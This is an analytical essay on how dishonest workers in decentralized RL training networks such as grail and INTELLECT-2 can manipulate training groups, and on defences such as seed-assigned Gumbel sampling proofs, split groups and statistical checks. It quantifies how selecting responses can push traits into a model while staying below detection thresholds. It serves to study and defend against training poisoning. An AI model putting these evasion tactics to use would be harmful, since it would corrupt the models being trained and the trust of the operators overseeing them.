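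Early in the deployment, Templar Research found that workers could generate text with a smaller model, or change the first few words of a response to give away the answer, and still pass the existing checks. Giving away the answer made responses much shorter because the model no longer had to reason. Templar Research therefore added a check on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, mainly their 10th percentile.

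INTELLECT-2's validators looked for two clusters of probabilities, near 1 and near 0, as a sign that a smaller model had written the text. But Templar Research also observed two clusters in honest text from several large models, and found direct measures of the pattern too unreliable to use. Even a check on the 10th percentile sometimes flags honest responses, so grail penalizes a worker only when a large share of its sampled responses fail.

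Grail's trainer uses responses from trusted workers while validators are still checking them, so a dishonest worker can influence about six minutes of training before it loses access. That limit applies only to manipulation that the validators can detect. Templar Research describes no check for responses that a worker generated but didn't submit.

But Grail's payments discourage selection. A worker's score grows with the fourth power of the number of valid responses it submits, so discarding half of them cuts its score relative to other workers to a sixteenth. The score also helps determine which workers the trainer trusts. The penalty matters less to a large operator that cares more about influence than payment. One A100 processor running the standard software produced about 128 responses per six-minute window, while the largest worker produced more than 7,000.

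Grail's method of selecting groups may encourage manipulation. The trainer receives three to four times as many responses as it can use, so it drops uniform groups and ranks the rest by a score that combines reward per token with the variance of their advantages. If advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, as in GRPO, that variance is the same for every mixed group. Without that division, it is largest when half the responses are correct, so the ranking would favour the groups that a dishonest worker has most reason to submit.

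*Bittensor Subnet 47* describes a different arrangement, in which participants train a 4-billion-parameter model themselves. They commit to 10,000 rows of data before learning which 320 the validators will check. If 100 of the rows were invalid, the validators would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The commitment prevents participants from changing their data once they know the sample, but it doesn't cover any responses they discarded before committing.

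Grail's published checks may differ from the ones it uses now, because these networks can change quickly. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the founder of the company behind grail announced in April 2026 that he was leaving Bittensor, although its subnets survived.

### Assigning the random numbers

A trainer can check that a group is complete by assigning each response a seed, from which the sampling program derives its random choices. If the trainer assigns sixteen seeds for a group of sixteen, each seed determines one correct response, given the model version, prompt and settings. A worker can generate more responses with other seeds, but they don't belong in the group.

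The validator doesn't need to generate the responses again if the worker uses Gumbel sampling. Suppose the next token can be 102, with probability 0.6, or 112, with probability 0.4. The program takes the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92, and adds a random number from the seed to each, say 0.2 and 0.9. The sums are −0.31 and −0.02, so it picks 112, which has the larger sum. When the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, this procedure picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

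A validator with the same seed can repeat these sums for every token in one pass over the response. Rounding changes the winning token only if two sums are nearly equal, so the validator can accept an occasional mismatch when the sums are that close. It would reject most responses generated with a different seed, because many of their tokens would lose by a wide margin.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports using Gumbel sampling proofs in a run that generated four million responses but didn't train a model. Verification took a median of 25 times less compute than generating the responses again. The company counted 37 false alarms, or 0.000925% of the responses. At that rate, a trainer checking every response in batches of 4,096, the size used in INTELLECT-2, would get about one false alarm every 26 batches.

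The announcement doesn't specify who chose the seeds, and what the proofs establish depends on who did. If the worker chooses them, a valid proof shows that the responses were sampled fairly, but not that the worker returned every response it generated. If the trainer assigns them, the same proof can show both, provided that the worker must return a response for every seed. An honest worker's machine can sometimes crash, so the trainer needs a rule for missing responses. The trainer could generate them itself, since the seed determines each response, and then no worker would benefit from leaving one out.

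A stricter option is to make the computation exactly reproducible, so that different machines produce identical text from the same seed. Gensyn, a company that builds decentralized training networks, designed Verde to settle disputes about such computations. When two machines' results differ, a referee finds the first operation where they diverge and recomputes only that operation. Exact reproducibility removes the need to tolerate near-ties, but it requires all machines to do arithmetic in the same order, which can make them slower.

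If the trainer assigns the prompts and seeds, verifies the responses and computes the rewards, a worker can no longer influence the group by selecting responses. Neither Jaghouar and colleagues nor Templar Research describes assigning seeds for generation.

### Splitting each group among workers

A simpler measure is to fill each group with responses from different workers, so that no worker controls the whole group. Whether this helps depends on how hard the prompts are.

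Suppose a worker supplies eight responses. If they fill one group of eight, the worker can push a trait by at most 0.50 under GRPO. If the worker instead supplies one response to each of eight groups, it can submit a correct response with the trait every time. The next table gives the average total push in that case, assuming no honest response has the trait.

| Honest success rate | All eight places in one group | One place in each of eight groups |
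|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Splitting groups cuts the worker's push by more than half on easy prompts but quadruples it on very hard ones. These figures assume that the worker can always find a suitable response, which takes many samples on hard prompts if it relies on selection. If 10% of responses are correct and one in twenty of those has the trait, the worker needs 200 samples on average to find each suitable response.

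A trainer could therefore split groups only for prompts that the model usually solves. Splitting can also cause delays, since a group isn't complete until its slowest worker delivers, and it relies on the workers having different operators. Grail's steep payment formula is partly meant to stop operators from posing as several workers. An operator who divides the same number of responses evenly between two workers earns only an eighth as much as with one.

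### Comparing workers on the same prompts

A trainer can also look for groups that would be unlikely under honest sampling. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time, the chance of exactly four successes in eight responses is

70 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0046,

or about 0.5%, where 70 is the number of ways to choose which four succeed. One such group isn't evidence of much, because a batch of 256 honest groups contains 1.2 of them on average. Repetition is more informative. For an honest worker that supplies 32 groups, the probabilities are:

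| Evenly split groups among 32 | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one | 13.7% |
| At least two | 1.0% |
| At least three | 0.04% |

An honest worker will occasionally produce even three such groups in a batch. If a trainer tests 100 honest workers on every batch and flags any with three or more, it will flag one about every 23 batches. A flag is therefore better treated as a reason to check more of a worker's responses than as a reason to expel it.

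These probabilities assume that every prompt has a success rate of 90%, not just that the average is 90%. Suppose the model always solves 80% of the prompts and solves each of the others half the time. The average is still 90%, but 5.5% of honest groups are evenly split, twelve times as many as before. A trainer that ignored this would flag honest workers that happened to get the harder prompts.

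Comparing workers on the same prompts avoids this problem. If each group is split across workers, the trainer already has several workers' responses to each prompt. Otherwise it has to assign some prompts to a second worker, and duplicating a tenth of the prompts increases generation compute by about a tenth.

The comparison needs a lot of data to detect occasional manipulation. Across 32 groups of eight, an honest worker with a 90% success rate averages 230.4 correct responses, with a standard deviation of 4.8. If a worker fills one group with four correct and four incorrect responses and fills the others honestly, its average falls by 3.2, well within ordinary variation. If it does this to four groups, the average falls by 12.8, or about 2.7 standard deviations. An honest worker does that badly roughly 0.4% of the time. More data makes smaller differences detectable, including harmless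 ones, since honest workers may use slightly different software or older versions of the model.

Success rates don't reveal selection by content, but the trainer can compare other features in the same way. Suppose a worker fills a group of twelve with the longest of 80 responses. If response lengths follow a bell curve, those twelve average about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's mean length. The average of twelve unselected responses typically varies by only 0.29 standard deviations, so even one such group would stand out. But the trainer has to know which features to measure. If the worker selected responses that contain a short remark about the weather, the success rate and average length would hardly change.
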